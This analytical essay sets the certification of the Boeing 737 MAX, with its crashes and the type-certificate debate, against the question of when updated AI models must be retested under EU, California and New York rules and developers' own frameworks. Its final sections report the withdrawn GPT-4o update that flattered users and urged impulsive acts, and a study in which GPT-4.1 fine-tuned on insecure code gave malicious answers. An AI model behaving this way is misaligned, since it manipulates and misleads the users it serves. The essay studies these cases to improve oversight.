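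The estimate of fifteen crashes was alarming, but it also implied that the next one was probably many years away. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft, each flying for 30 years, is one crash for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. Fewer than 400 were flying in early 2019, so the FAA could expect to wait about 24 years for the next crash. The second crash came 14 weeks after the analysis. At the estimated rate, the chance of a crash that soon was about 1 per cent.

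The assumption about crews already looked doubtful, although one early crash does not prove that an estimate was wrong. Of the two crews known to have faced the failure by then, one had died and the other had found the right response only after several MCAS activations. The FAA had no good evidence that adding a page to the manual would raise the share of crews responding correctly to 99 per cent.

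### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The Ethiopian crew had that directive. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reconstructed their flight in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019). The aircraft took off normally from Addis Ababa at 08:38 local time on 10 March. Just after liftoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15, and the captain's stick-shaker started. He engaged the autopilot on his third attempt, but it disconnected after about half a minute. By then the crew had raised the flaps, so MCAS could activate.

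At 08:40:00 MCAS moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain trimmed it back only slightly before MCAS acted again and moved it to 0.4. He then trimmed for longer, bringing it back to 2.3. At 08:40:35 the first officer called for the cutout switches and the captain agreed. The next MCAS command had no effect.

The crew had used the stabilizer cutout switches, the central step in the procedure, about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. But the switches stop the stabilizer where it is, and it was still far too nose-down. The crew also left the engines at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft accelerated past its maximum operating speed, which increased the force of the air on the stabilizer. When the first officer tried to trim by hand, he reported that it was not working.

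Both pilots kept pulling on their columns for more than two minutes. At 08:43:11 the recorder logged two short electric trim inputs that moved the stabilizer slightly, so the crew had evidently turned the motor back on. MCAS acted again seconds later, and the aircraft went into a dive and did not recover. The recording ended at 08:43:44.

This explains why the same switches saved one flight and not the others. Flight 043's crew used them while they could still trim by hand, and after one mistaken attempt to turn the trim motor back on, they left it off. The Lion Air 610 crew never used them. The Ethiopian crew used them quickly, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and gaining speed, and they then restored power to the motor, which allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer again.

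### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

Ethiopia published its final report in late December 2022. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the report gave this probable cause: a false angle-of-attack reading triggered repeated MCAS commands, and the crew could not recover from the system's activation. The investigators attributed the false reading to electrical faults that dated from the aircraft's manufacture.

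The US and French investigators publicly objected to Ethiopia's report, which is rare. The NTSB (2022) released its comments itself because Ethiopia had left them out of the report. It agreed that MCAS should be part of the probable cause. But it argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in force at the time, and that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance.

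The Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), the French accident investigator, thought the Ethiopian crew's actions and poor coordination in the two minutes before MCAS first acted had contributed to the accident. During that time, when crews are trained to respond to a stick-shaker and unreliable airspeed, the pilots were trying to engage the autopilot.

In further comments in January, the NTSB (2023) reported no evidence for the electrical explanation and concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane. The recorded data fit an impact better than an electrical fault. The sensor's reading jumped within a second, and its heater registered a fault moments later, as it would if the vane had broken off. An electrical fault could also have affected both the reading and the heater, but Lion Air's original sensor shows that the computers can detect and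 reject at least some bad electrical signals.

Ethiopia owns the airline and the United States had certified the aircraft, so each government had something to protect. That makes the BEA's view of the crew more valuable, since France is home to Airbus and had no obvious reason to shield Boeing. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, also thought the report should have explored "a multitude of issues" about the crew's response, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*.

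The NTSB's criticism is fair, but it does not excuse the design. Even if the crew could have regained control, as the NTSB argues, investigators still have to explain why the pilots did not. Part of the explanation is that they faced a false stall warning, instruments that disagreed and a trim wheel they could not turn.

### Would better pilots or better maintenance have been enough?

Some people argued that competent crews would have saved both aircraft. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, said at a hearing in May 2019 that US-trained pilots would have coped. The investigations found evidence for this view. The crew of Flight 043 landed safely. The captain of Lion Air 610 kept the aircraft under control through 21 MCAS activations in a row, and it went into its final dive only after he handed control to the first officer, whose training records mentioned repeated difficulty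 with manual flying. In Ethiopia, the aircraft would probably have remained controllable if the crew had used less thrust and more nose-up trim before using the cutout switches.

There is an equally strong case that poor maintenance contributed to the Lion Air crash. A careful repair, a proper installation test or a complete log entry might each have prevented it.

Pilots' representatives replied that this judged the crews by knowledge they did not have. Daniel Carey, president of the Allied Pilots Association, told a House hearing in June 2019 that it was presumptuous to claim US-trained pilots would not have crashed, and he criticized Boeing for not telling pilots about MCAS. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the same hearing that he had tried the emergency in a simulator and, even knowing what was coming, could see how a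 crew might run out of time.

This reply is strongest for Lion Air 610, whose pilots had never heard of MCAS, and weaker for the Ethiopian crew, who flew four months after the directive, though reading a procedure is not the same as practicing it in a simulator. KNKT's timings also support the pilots. The Lion Air 610 captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, but he did not use the electric trim until MCAS had finished, about ten seconds after it started. He reacted promptly to the heavy column he could feel, but Boeing had assumed that he would also trim.

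Better maintenance alone could not have protected the whole fleet. If the NTSB is right that a bird struck the sensor, no repair shop or engineer could have prevented the false reading in Ethiopia. Maintenance can make some sensor faults rarer, but a sensor on the outside of an aircraft will sometimes break.

Better pilots would help whatever the trigger, but they would have to recover almost every time, and only one of the three crews that faced the failure survived. If a sensor gives a false high reading once in a million flight hours, as in the earlier example, and 99 crews in 100 recover, there would be one crash every 100 million hours, ten times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. To meet the limit, 999 crews in 1,000 would have to recover. Even then, the design would break the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

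So better work by pilots or engineers could have saved one or both of these flights, but the original MCAS would still have been unacceptable. In 2020 the FAA required changes to maintenance and training as well as software. The sensor's manufacturer added an independent final check to its repair manual to catch errors like Xtra's, and airlines had to test both angle-of-attack sensors on every MAX before it flew passengers again.

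## Whether a new type certificate would have prevented the crashes

Many critics think the FAA should have made Boeing apply for a new type certificate for the MAX. Boeing would then have had to show that the whole aircraft met the rules in force when it applied. The official reviews disagree about whether this would have made the MAX safer.

Critics of the derivative route make three claims that are easy to confuse:

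- The route was unlawful, because the FAA's own rules required a new certificate.
- The route was lawful but too narrow, because it let Boeing and the FAA skip checks that would have exposed the danger of MCAS.
- The route gave Boeing bad incentives, because the company gained by keeping the MAX as close as possible to older 737s.

A critic can be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

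### Whether the FAA followed its rules

The evidence suggests that the approval route was lawful. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the regulations and guidance of the time in deciding that the MAX could be approved under the 737's existing type certificate, and that FAA staff had no doubt it qualified. The Special Committee agreed. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the harshest reviewers, criticized the rules themselves, writing that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed the regulatory system to be "fundamentally flawed".

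But the international panel also found that the FAA had not clearly defined key words such as "substantial" and "affect", and that its officials disagreed about how to apply the Changed Product Rule. A rule this loose is hard to break, so complying with it is weak evidence that approving the MAX as a derivative was wise.

### The experts' answer and its critics

In nearly all its interviews, the Special Committee asked whether a new type certificate would have changed the level of scrutiny the MAX received and whether it would have produced a safer aircraft. Every expert said no to both. The committee explained that a new certificate would have required Boeing to recertify the parts of the 737-800 that the changes did not affect. MCAS was new to the MAX, so Boeing had to certify it either way.

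The committee heard from the FAA, NASA, the NTSB, six unions and staff associations, five trade associations, and companies including Boeing and Airbus. Agreement among such different groups is some evidence that they are right, since a pilots' union has no obvious reason to defend an FAA decision. But the committee reported the experts' answer without their reasons, and many of the organizations build aircraft or represent companies that do.

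The day after the report came out, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees aviation, wrote to the Transportation Secretary that it "falls short" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell to Chao*, 2020). In June 2020 a Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the same committee that the experts' conclusion was "utterly incorrect". He argued that the amended certificate had let Boeing avoid safety rules written since 1967 and had "severely limited" the study of how pilots would interact with the aircraft's systems.

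The House committee staff quoted his letter but claimed only that a new certificate "may have helped" to expose the risks of the MAX's new technology. They thought Boeing's engineers treated MCAS as a small, separate addition because the MAX was a derivative, and so did not examine closely enough how an MCAS failure would affect other systems and the pilots.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the Changed Product Rule worked for changes that can be judged one at a time, but did not adequately address the cumulative effect of many changes or how systems interact with one another and with people. Boeing had presented each change and its affected areas separately and shown compliance rule by rule. According to the panel, the rule was designed to start from the assumption that the changes affect the whole aircraft unless there is reason to think otherwise.

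The Special Committee reached similar conclusions. After reporting the experts' answer, it said that the FAA should require more consideration of how changed parts interact with the rest of an aircraft, and of the cumulative effect of multiple changes over time. It also noted that nobody had been required to assess the MAX's overall safety in operation. The two reviews found largely the same gaps, but they differ on whether a new certificate would have filled them.

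### The argument for a new certificate

Set out step by step, the argument that a new certificate would have prevented the crashes is this:

1. Current rules would have applied to the whole of the MAX.
2. Those rules would have forced Boeing to change the cockpit alerts or the way MCAS used its sensors.
3. Reviewers would have examined the aircraft as a whole.
4. That examination would have caught the danger of MCAS.

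Stricter rules would have produced a different aircraft, according to steps 1 and 2, and so would closer scrutiny, according to steps 3 and 4. Either one might have been enough to prevent the crashes.

### Whether current rules would have changed the design

A new type certificate would have required the MAX to meet more of the current rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted about 40 regulations with exceptions in the MAX's certification basis, and none of those exceptions would have been available to a new aircraft.

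Under a new type certificate, the current alerting rule would have applied in full, so the MAX would have needed either a modern alerting system or a public exemption. This is hard to reconcile with the experts' view that the aircraft would have been no safer. Perhaps they expected the FAA to grant the exemption, or thought better alerts would have made little difference.

But better alerts would not have stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down. The most important rule for MCAS was 14 CFR 25.1309, the general rule on system safety, under which Boeing rated the system's failures. The FAA had already applied the latest version of that rule to the MAX. The international panel criticized the accompanying guidance, calling it "geriatric" because the FAA had not acted on an advisory group's 2001 proposals. A new certificate would not have updated the guidance, so Boeing could still have made the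 same assumptions about pilots, given MCAS the same hazard class and kept the single sensor.

Two other standards might have changed the outcome. One is 14 CFR 25.1302, which requires manufacturers to design cockpit equipment so that trained crews can use it safely, alone and in combination with other equipment. The FAA applied this rule to only part of the MAX, although the official record implied that it covered the whole aircraft. Boeing did not identify MCAS as covered by the rule, and nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with it.

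A new certificate would have extended the rule to the entire cockpit. But MCAS was one of the changes, so Boeing arguably should have assessed it under the rule even without a new certificate. With one, Boeing could still have left MCAS out of the assessment by arguing that the rule covers equipment meant for the crew's use and that pilots did not operate MCAS.

The other standard concerns stall identification systems, which make it unmistakable to pilots that the aircraft is stalling, for instance by pushing the nose down. The panel thought MCAS and related functions might amount to such a system. If so, a design that a single failure could trigger would not have been acceptable under the FAA's guidance. This is the most direct objection to the single sensor in any of the standards. But the guidance was already in force for the MAX, so the FAA could have applied it without requiring a new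 certificate if it had classified MCAS as a stall identification system.

A new type certificate would probably have led to better alerts, but it would not by itself have required MCAS to use a second sensor.

### Whether reviewers would have seen the whole aircraft

The FAA would have had to look again at the parts the MAX inherited if the plane had needed a new certificate. The most important was the angle-of-attack sensing system, which Boeing had not changed from the NG. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that none of the MAX's changes, including MCAS, affected that system.

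The Changed Product Rule covers the areas that a change affects, and MCAS did not affect the sensors. But a faulty sensor could now cause MCAS to push the nose down, as well as set off a false stall warning. The panel recommended widening the FAA's review to include "areas affecting a change", so that an old part would be reviewed when a new system relied on it.

This is the best evidence that the derivative route was too narrow, because on a new aircraft nobody could have set the sensors aside as already approved. Still, even on the derivative route, Boeing had to consider how MCAS might fail, including through false sensor readings. It did, and judged that relying on one sensor was acceptable. The gap in the rule made that mistake easier to miss, but Boeing could have made it on a new aircraft too.

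A new type certificate would have added many more requirements to check, but reviewing every part does not necessarily show how the parts work together. The panel found that the certification process was so detailed that people could lose sight of the whole. Some Boeing engineers told the panel that the process emphasized meeting individual requirements, but not necessarily understanding the safety reasons behind them.

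MCAS was already easy to overlook. The Special Committee published a list of 12 changes that Boeing had identified as significant when it applied, and MCAS came under the eleventh, "system revisions". An application for a new type certificate would have covered every system on the aircraft, and MCAS might have been even less visible in it.

### Whether scrutiny would have exposed MCAS

Boeing was using the stabilizer, whose established purpose was to trim the aircraft, to change how the control column felt. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood this, they would probably have required an issue paper on it, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

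The FAA could have required the revised hazard assessment under the amended certificate, but it did not, because its staff had only fragments of information about MCAS. A new certificate might have put more specialists to work on the flight controls, but it would not have made Boeing send them the assessment.

The same assumptions about pilots would probably also have gone unchallenged, because manufacturers used the same FAA guidance on reaction times for new and changed aircraft. The panel cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance assumed to recognize and respond to problems, even ones they expected. The NTSB's 2019 concern about untested assumptions also covered "newly certified type designs".

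Closer scrutiny would have given the FAA another chance to notice the danger, but there is little reason to think the agency would have noticed it unless Boeing had also disclosed more or the FAA had questioned its own guidance.

### The Boeing 787 battery

The review for a new type certificate can miss a similar mistake, as it did with the Boeing 787. On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston, and a mechanic found a lithium-ion battery on fire. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed during an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. Regulators grounded the 787 worldwide for about three and a half months.

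The NTSB found that one of the Boston battery's eight cells had overheated because of a short circuit, and that the overheating had spread to the other seven. Boeing had assumed that a short circuit would make only the affected cell release its contents, without a fire. Its safety assessment did not discuss or justify this assumption, or consider what would happen if it was wrong. Neither Boeing's reviewers nor the FAA's noticed that the assessment had left out the most severe effects.

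Boeing had predicted that a cell would vent in this way about once in 10 million flight hours. It happened on two aircraft in the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours, more than 380 times the predicted rate.

The FAA wrote a special condition with nine requirements for the 787's battery, but did not require a test of whether overheating could spread from cell to cell. Boeing used a draft revision of the system safety guidance instead of the outdated version it used for the MAX, but the NTSB found that Boeing's analysis did not appear to be consistent with that draft.

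Boeing assumed that failures of the 787's battery and of the MAX's MCAS would have limited consequences. In both cases it did not adequately examine what would happen if that assumption was wrong, and the FAA accepted the result. The 787 had the kind of full review that critics wanted for the MAX, but nobody caught the error about its battery. This is only one case, so it cannot show how often a new certificate catches such errors.

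### The Airbus A320neo's pitch corrections

The A320neo, the MAX's main competitor, was also a derivative with new engines. European regulators approved the first version in November 2015 as a significant change to an aircraft first certified in 1988, according to the Special Committee. The FAA had also classified the MAX as a significant change.

The A320neo family needed corrections to its pitch control, too. In July 2019 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered changes to the flight manual of the A321neo, the longest model. EASA's *AD No. 2019-0171* (2019) states that an analysis of one of the aircraft's flight-control computers showed that the nose could pitch too far in certain conditions. The FAA adopted the same restrictions, according to the Department of Transportation.

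FlightGlobal reported that the pitch-up problem would occur only if four conditions coincided, including a height below 100 feet and a center of gravity unusually far back. Airbus expected to have a software correction ready in the third quarter of 2020. In August 2019, analysis and laboratory tests revealed a pitch-up problem in the smaller A320neo as well, and EASA limited how far forward or back its center of gravity could be, FlightGlobal reported.

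| | 737 MAX | Boeing 787 | A320neo family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Amended | New | Amended |
| Original design approved | 1967 | As the 787 | 1988 |
| Problem | A false sensor reading could push the nose down repeatedly | A short circuit in one battery cell could spread | The nose could pitch up too far in rare conditions |
| How it came to light | Two fatal crashes | Two battery failures | Analysis and laboratory tests |
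| First major response | Grounding | Grounding | Changes to flight manuals |

The A320neo's problems also got through certification, but Airbus and the regulators dealt with them before an accident happened. An amended certificate therefore doesn't by itself make a disaster likely. The comparison is limited because the Airbus problems required a much rarer combination of events than one broken sensor, and engineers had more chance to find them before they caused harm.

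Airbus also started from a newer design. Modern alerting systems were common on new airliners by the time regulators certified the A320. The 737 still had what the Joint Authorities Technical Review called a federated architecture, in which each flight-control function has its own computer, only loosely connected to the others. The panel noted that regulators had no criteria for deciding when a design is too old to support the safety improvements in newer rules. The age of the starting design may therefore matter more than whether the certificate is new or amended.

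A later Airbus problem does not belong in this comparison, although it is sometimes included. In late 2025, regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify certain elevator computers after an A320 pitched down without a command. AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025) reports that Airbus blamed the risk of intense solar radiation corrupting data. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers older models as well as the neo, so the neo's changes did not cause the fault.

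### How the certificate affected Boeing's choices

The claim about incentives has better support than the claim that a full review would have caught MCAS. When a manufacturer amends a certificate, the FAA concentrates on what is new, so the manufacturer benefits from presenting a new feature as part of an old one. Boeing employees planned to do this by describing MCAS as an addition to the speed trim system. If the MAX had been certified as a new aircraft, the speed trim system would have needed approval too, so describing MCAS that way would have helped Boeing less.

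But a new type certificate might not have removed the pressure to avoid simulator training. The FAA decides separately whether two aircraft can share a type rating, and Boeing's 757 and 767 share one despite having different type certificates. Boeing could have sought a new certificate for the MAX and still promised airlines that NG pilots would need little training, though a modern alerting system would have made that promise harder to keep.

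A requirement for a new certificate might also have changed which aircraft Boeing built. The Special Committee asked its experts about a new certificate "for the 737 MAX 8", and so assumed that Boeing would have built the same aircraft. But Boeing chose the MAX over an entirely new design largely because it would be cheaper and quicker. If the MAX had needed to meet every current rule, it would have lost some of that advantage.

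A new design could have stood higher off the ground, with room for large engines in a more conventional position under the wings, and might never have needed MCAS. This is the most plausible way a stricter rule would have prevented these two crashes, and the experts' answer does not address it. But that outcome depends on a business decision that nobody can reconstruct with confidence, and a new aircraft could have had dangerous faults of its own.

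### Would stricter rules deter safety improvements?

Defenders of amended certificates argue that stricter rules could make flying less safe. A derivative usually meets more recent rules than the aircraft it replaces. If approval becomes too expensive, the manufacturer may keep building the old model, and airlines may keep flying it. The Special Committee agreed, writing that amended certificates allow safety improvements that manufacturers might otherwise delay until they needed a new certificate.

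The argument is sound in principle, but its strength depends on how many improvements manufacturers would abandon. In an invented example, an old model would have 100 accidents over its remaining life. Replacing it with a derivative approved under the present rule would prevent 20 of them, and replacing it with one that met all current requirements would prevent 25. If a stricter rule required full compliance but made manufacturers abandon one upgrade in five, it would prevent 20 accidents on average, the same as the present rule. The stricter rule would therefore be safer only if manufacturers abandoned fewer than one in five. The committee gave no figures of this kind when it made the argument.

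The MAX is a poor example of an upgrade that a stricter rule might have deterred. Boeing developed it mainly to save fuel and compete with Airbus, and the NG it replaced had a good safety record. That competition also made Boeing unlikely to respond to a stricter rule by staying with the NG. The objection is more persuasive for a modest change whose main benefit is safety, such as a better cockpit display, because airlines may not pay enough extra to cover the cost of a full approval.

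What the stricter rule requires also matters. Bringing every old part up to current standards can mean redesigning much of the aircraft, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review mostly asked for more analysis. It said manufacturers should assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until they show otherwise, and the FAA should hold mandatory reviews of how the aircraft's systems could fail together, including how the crew would respond. It also said the amount of analysis should be in proportion to the change's effect on the aircraft. Under this approach, a manufacturer improving a display would have little extra to do, while Boeing would have had to trace a false sensor reading through MCAS, the cockpit alerts and the pilots' reactions.

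## When an updated AI model must be tested and documented again

The MAX 8 was the thirteenth 737 model in fifty years. AI developers can release several versions of a model in one year, and they sometimes change a model without changing its name. They and their regulators therefore have to decide much more often whether a change calls for new tests and new documents.

### How one model becomes many versions

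Developers train large language models in three main stages, as Shankar (2026) describes in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict text from a huge amount of general material. The developer then improves it with higher-quality material on particular subjects. Finally, post-training turns the base model into an assistant that can reason and use tools. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

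A developer can repeat the later stages as often as it likes. It can train a different assistant from the same base model, or continue training one it has already released. It can also change what users get without further training, by rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) or by giving the model new tools. A model that could only explain how to break into a server may be able to do it once it has a command line.

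Version numbers don't record any of this, because developers choose them freely. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 by training the base of Fable 5.0 for longer. He also thought Claude Opus 5.0 might have used less computation than the lower-numbered Opus 4.8. He may be wrong about both, but outsiders have to guess because developers usually keep such details secret. Boeing, by contrast, had to name the 737-800 as its starting point and give the FAA a list of 201 differences.

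### What the European Union counts as a new model

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The act does not specify when a modified model becomes a new one. The Commission set out its interpretation in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

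Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its "large pre-training run". Any later development by the same provider, before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle". The Commission chose this broad definition because developers compress models, merge them and train them on one another's outputs, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. The law firm Orrick (*EU Commission*, 2025) interprets the guidelines to mean that such development never creates a new model.

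A provider could therefore release five versions of one base model under five names, and the Commission would treat them as one model. The provider must still update the model's documentation for each version. If the model is among the most capable, the provider must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks to public health, security and the like, for as long as the model is in use. The act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations).

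The guidelines set a different rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computation as an indicator, so the company takes on a provider's duties if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used in the original training. These duties normally cover only the modification, but if the original model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it instead uses a third of the act's own threshold, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

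Suppose training a model took 6 × 10^25 operations and someone then trains it for another 3 × 10^25. An outside company that does this becomes the provider of a new model, but if the original provider does it, the result still counts as the same model.

The rule makes sense as a way of assigning responsibility. The original provider remains responsible for its model but cannot foresee how an outsider will change it, so without the rule nobody would have to assess the result. The test is less useful for measuring how much a model has changed. The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, and chose it partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

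### Material changes and "similarly safe" models

The EU's code of practice covers what a provider has to do when it updates its own model. The code is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why the risks are acceptable.

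The signatory must update that report when it has reason to think that a change has materially undermined the explanation. The code's examples include further post-training, access to new tools and more computation while the model answers. If the signatory made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the updated model. The code therefore covers changes that involve no training, which neither the one-third test nor a version number would reveal.

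The code also sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed. Signatories normally have to use independent evaluators, but they may skip this for a similarly safe model, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They judge similarity partly by whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They also do not have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and reports for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

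This exception is reasonable because a provider that has tested a large model thoroughly learns little by repeating every test on a smaller, weaker version, and outside evaluators are scarce. But benchmarks can show that two models are similar only in what they measure. And if an exempted model can serve as the comparison for the next one, a series of small changes could produce a model very different from the last one that outsiders tested. Aviation regulators proposed a fixed reference design to deal with the same problem.

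### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

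The California law lets each large developer decide how much modification is substantial, but requires it to publish a safety framework that explains how it decides. New York copied the arrangement in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the framework must cover how the developer determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Under the California law, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, so it must follow the definition it publishes. But a developer that defines the term narrowly can comply with the law and publish little.

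California could have borrowed a definition from an older state law. That law requires developers to document the data they used to train a generative AI system, and to do so again after a "substantial modification", according to the digest of SB 53 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*). The law defines the term as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). "Materially" is also vague, but a court could at least apply it to two developers in the same way.

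New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then. In November 2026 the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce it, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI.

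| Rule | What calls for new work | Who makes the first judgement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | A new large pretraining run or, for another company's changes, more than a third of the original computation | The provider or the company modifying the model | In use, not binding |
| EU code of practice | A change that materially undermines the case that risks are acceptable | The signatory | In use, voluntary |
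| California SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The developer | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The developer | In force from January 2027 |

Under all four, the developer is the first to judge whether its change matters. Under the FAA's rule, the manufacturer also makes the first proposal, but the FAA makes the final decision before the aircraft flies passengers. Neither state law has an official confirm the developer's classification before release.

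### What the developers' own frameworks require

Because the state laws leave so much to developers, the companies' own frameworks matter a good deal. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both began with numerical triggers. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests for every sixfold increase in "effective compute" (the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in methods) and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

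The second part of Anthropic's old trigger was a sensible precaution against a series of small updates. Six minor releases, none a notable advance on the last, would still have led to a full assessment once enough time had passed.

Both companies later relied more on judgement. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around risk reports that cover its models together and appear every three to six months. If it releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than those in the last one, it must discuss how the new model affects that report's analysis.

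The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, as well as incremental updates that unexpectedly increase a model's capabilities. It also covers a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the company's earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

There were good reasons to drop the numbers, since effective compute is difficult to calculate and a small increase in it can bring a dangerous new skill. The FAA's rulemaking committee also opposed using any single numerical test to decide whether a change is substantial. But outsiders cannot easily check whether a company was right to consider an improvement immaterial, whereas they could in principle have checked whether a fourfold increase had occurred.

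All three frameworks also focus mainly on increases in capability, especially skills that could contribute to very severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A version that is no more capable than its predecessor but behaves worse may not require a new assessment under any of them.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released such a version between 24 and 25 April 2025, as an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The company had already made several major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness under the same name. Users soon noticed that the new version was excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's account, published on 2 May, it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

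OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes meant to help the model make better use of users' feedback, what it remembered about them, and more recent data. One change added a training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought that users' ratings in particular may favor agreeable answers.

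OpenAI ran the model through automated evaluations, checked it for serious safety risks, had experienced staff try it out and gave it to a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that specifically measured flattery. It relied on the figures, which showed no problem, over its testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

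Two of these failures also occurred with the MAX. Boeing presented its changes to the aircraft one at a time, and its simulator tests left out the alarms. OpenAI's figures were reassuring partly because none of them measured what had gone wrong.

The users' test was also a poor check on this change, because a model that flatters people should do well on it. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users approved of and then asked whether users approved of the result.

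The current rules might not have caught the update either. In the EU, the updated GPT-4o would have counted as the same model, and OpenAI would have had to reassess the model only if it thought the change had materially undermined its case on systemic risk. In California, if GPT-4o counted as a frontier model, OpenAI would have needed a new report only if it considered the update substantial. OpenAI had expected the change to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance.

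OpenAI responded by changing its own process. It said it would treat behavioral problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to stop a release even when the metrics looked good, add tests for flattery, and announce even subtle updates. The first change matters most, because testers may notice a fault that nobody thought to measure, but this only helps if their impressions can delay a launch.

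### Releases with and without a system card

On 14 April 2025, ten days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers. It did not publish a system card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card. When OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT the following month, Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, added that the model offered no new ways of interacting with it and was not more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already documented.

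This reasoning is close to the EU code's argument for similarly safe models and may well have been right about the most severe risks. But the code calls for the provider to establish the similarity by testing. OpenAI announced its conclusion when it released the model, without a card to support it, and began to publish some safety results for the model only in May.

Meanwhile, Owain Evans, an outside AI safety researcher, reported that when he and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions more often than GPT-4o did after the same training. Ordinary users would not have seen this behavior, since it appeared only after unusual training. But the result shows that a model can be less capable than the most advanced models and still differ from its predecessor in ways that matter for safety, especially if customers can fine-tune it.

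OpenAI also used "frontier" in a different sense from SB 53. The company was comparing GPT-4.1 with its most capable models, whereas the law defines a frontier model by the number of operations used to train it, so a model can meet one definition without meeting the other.

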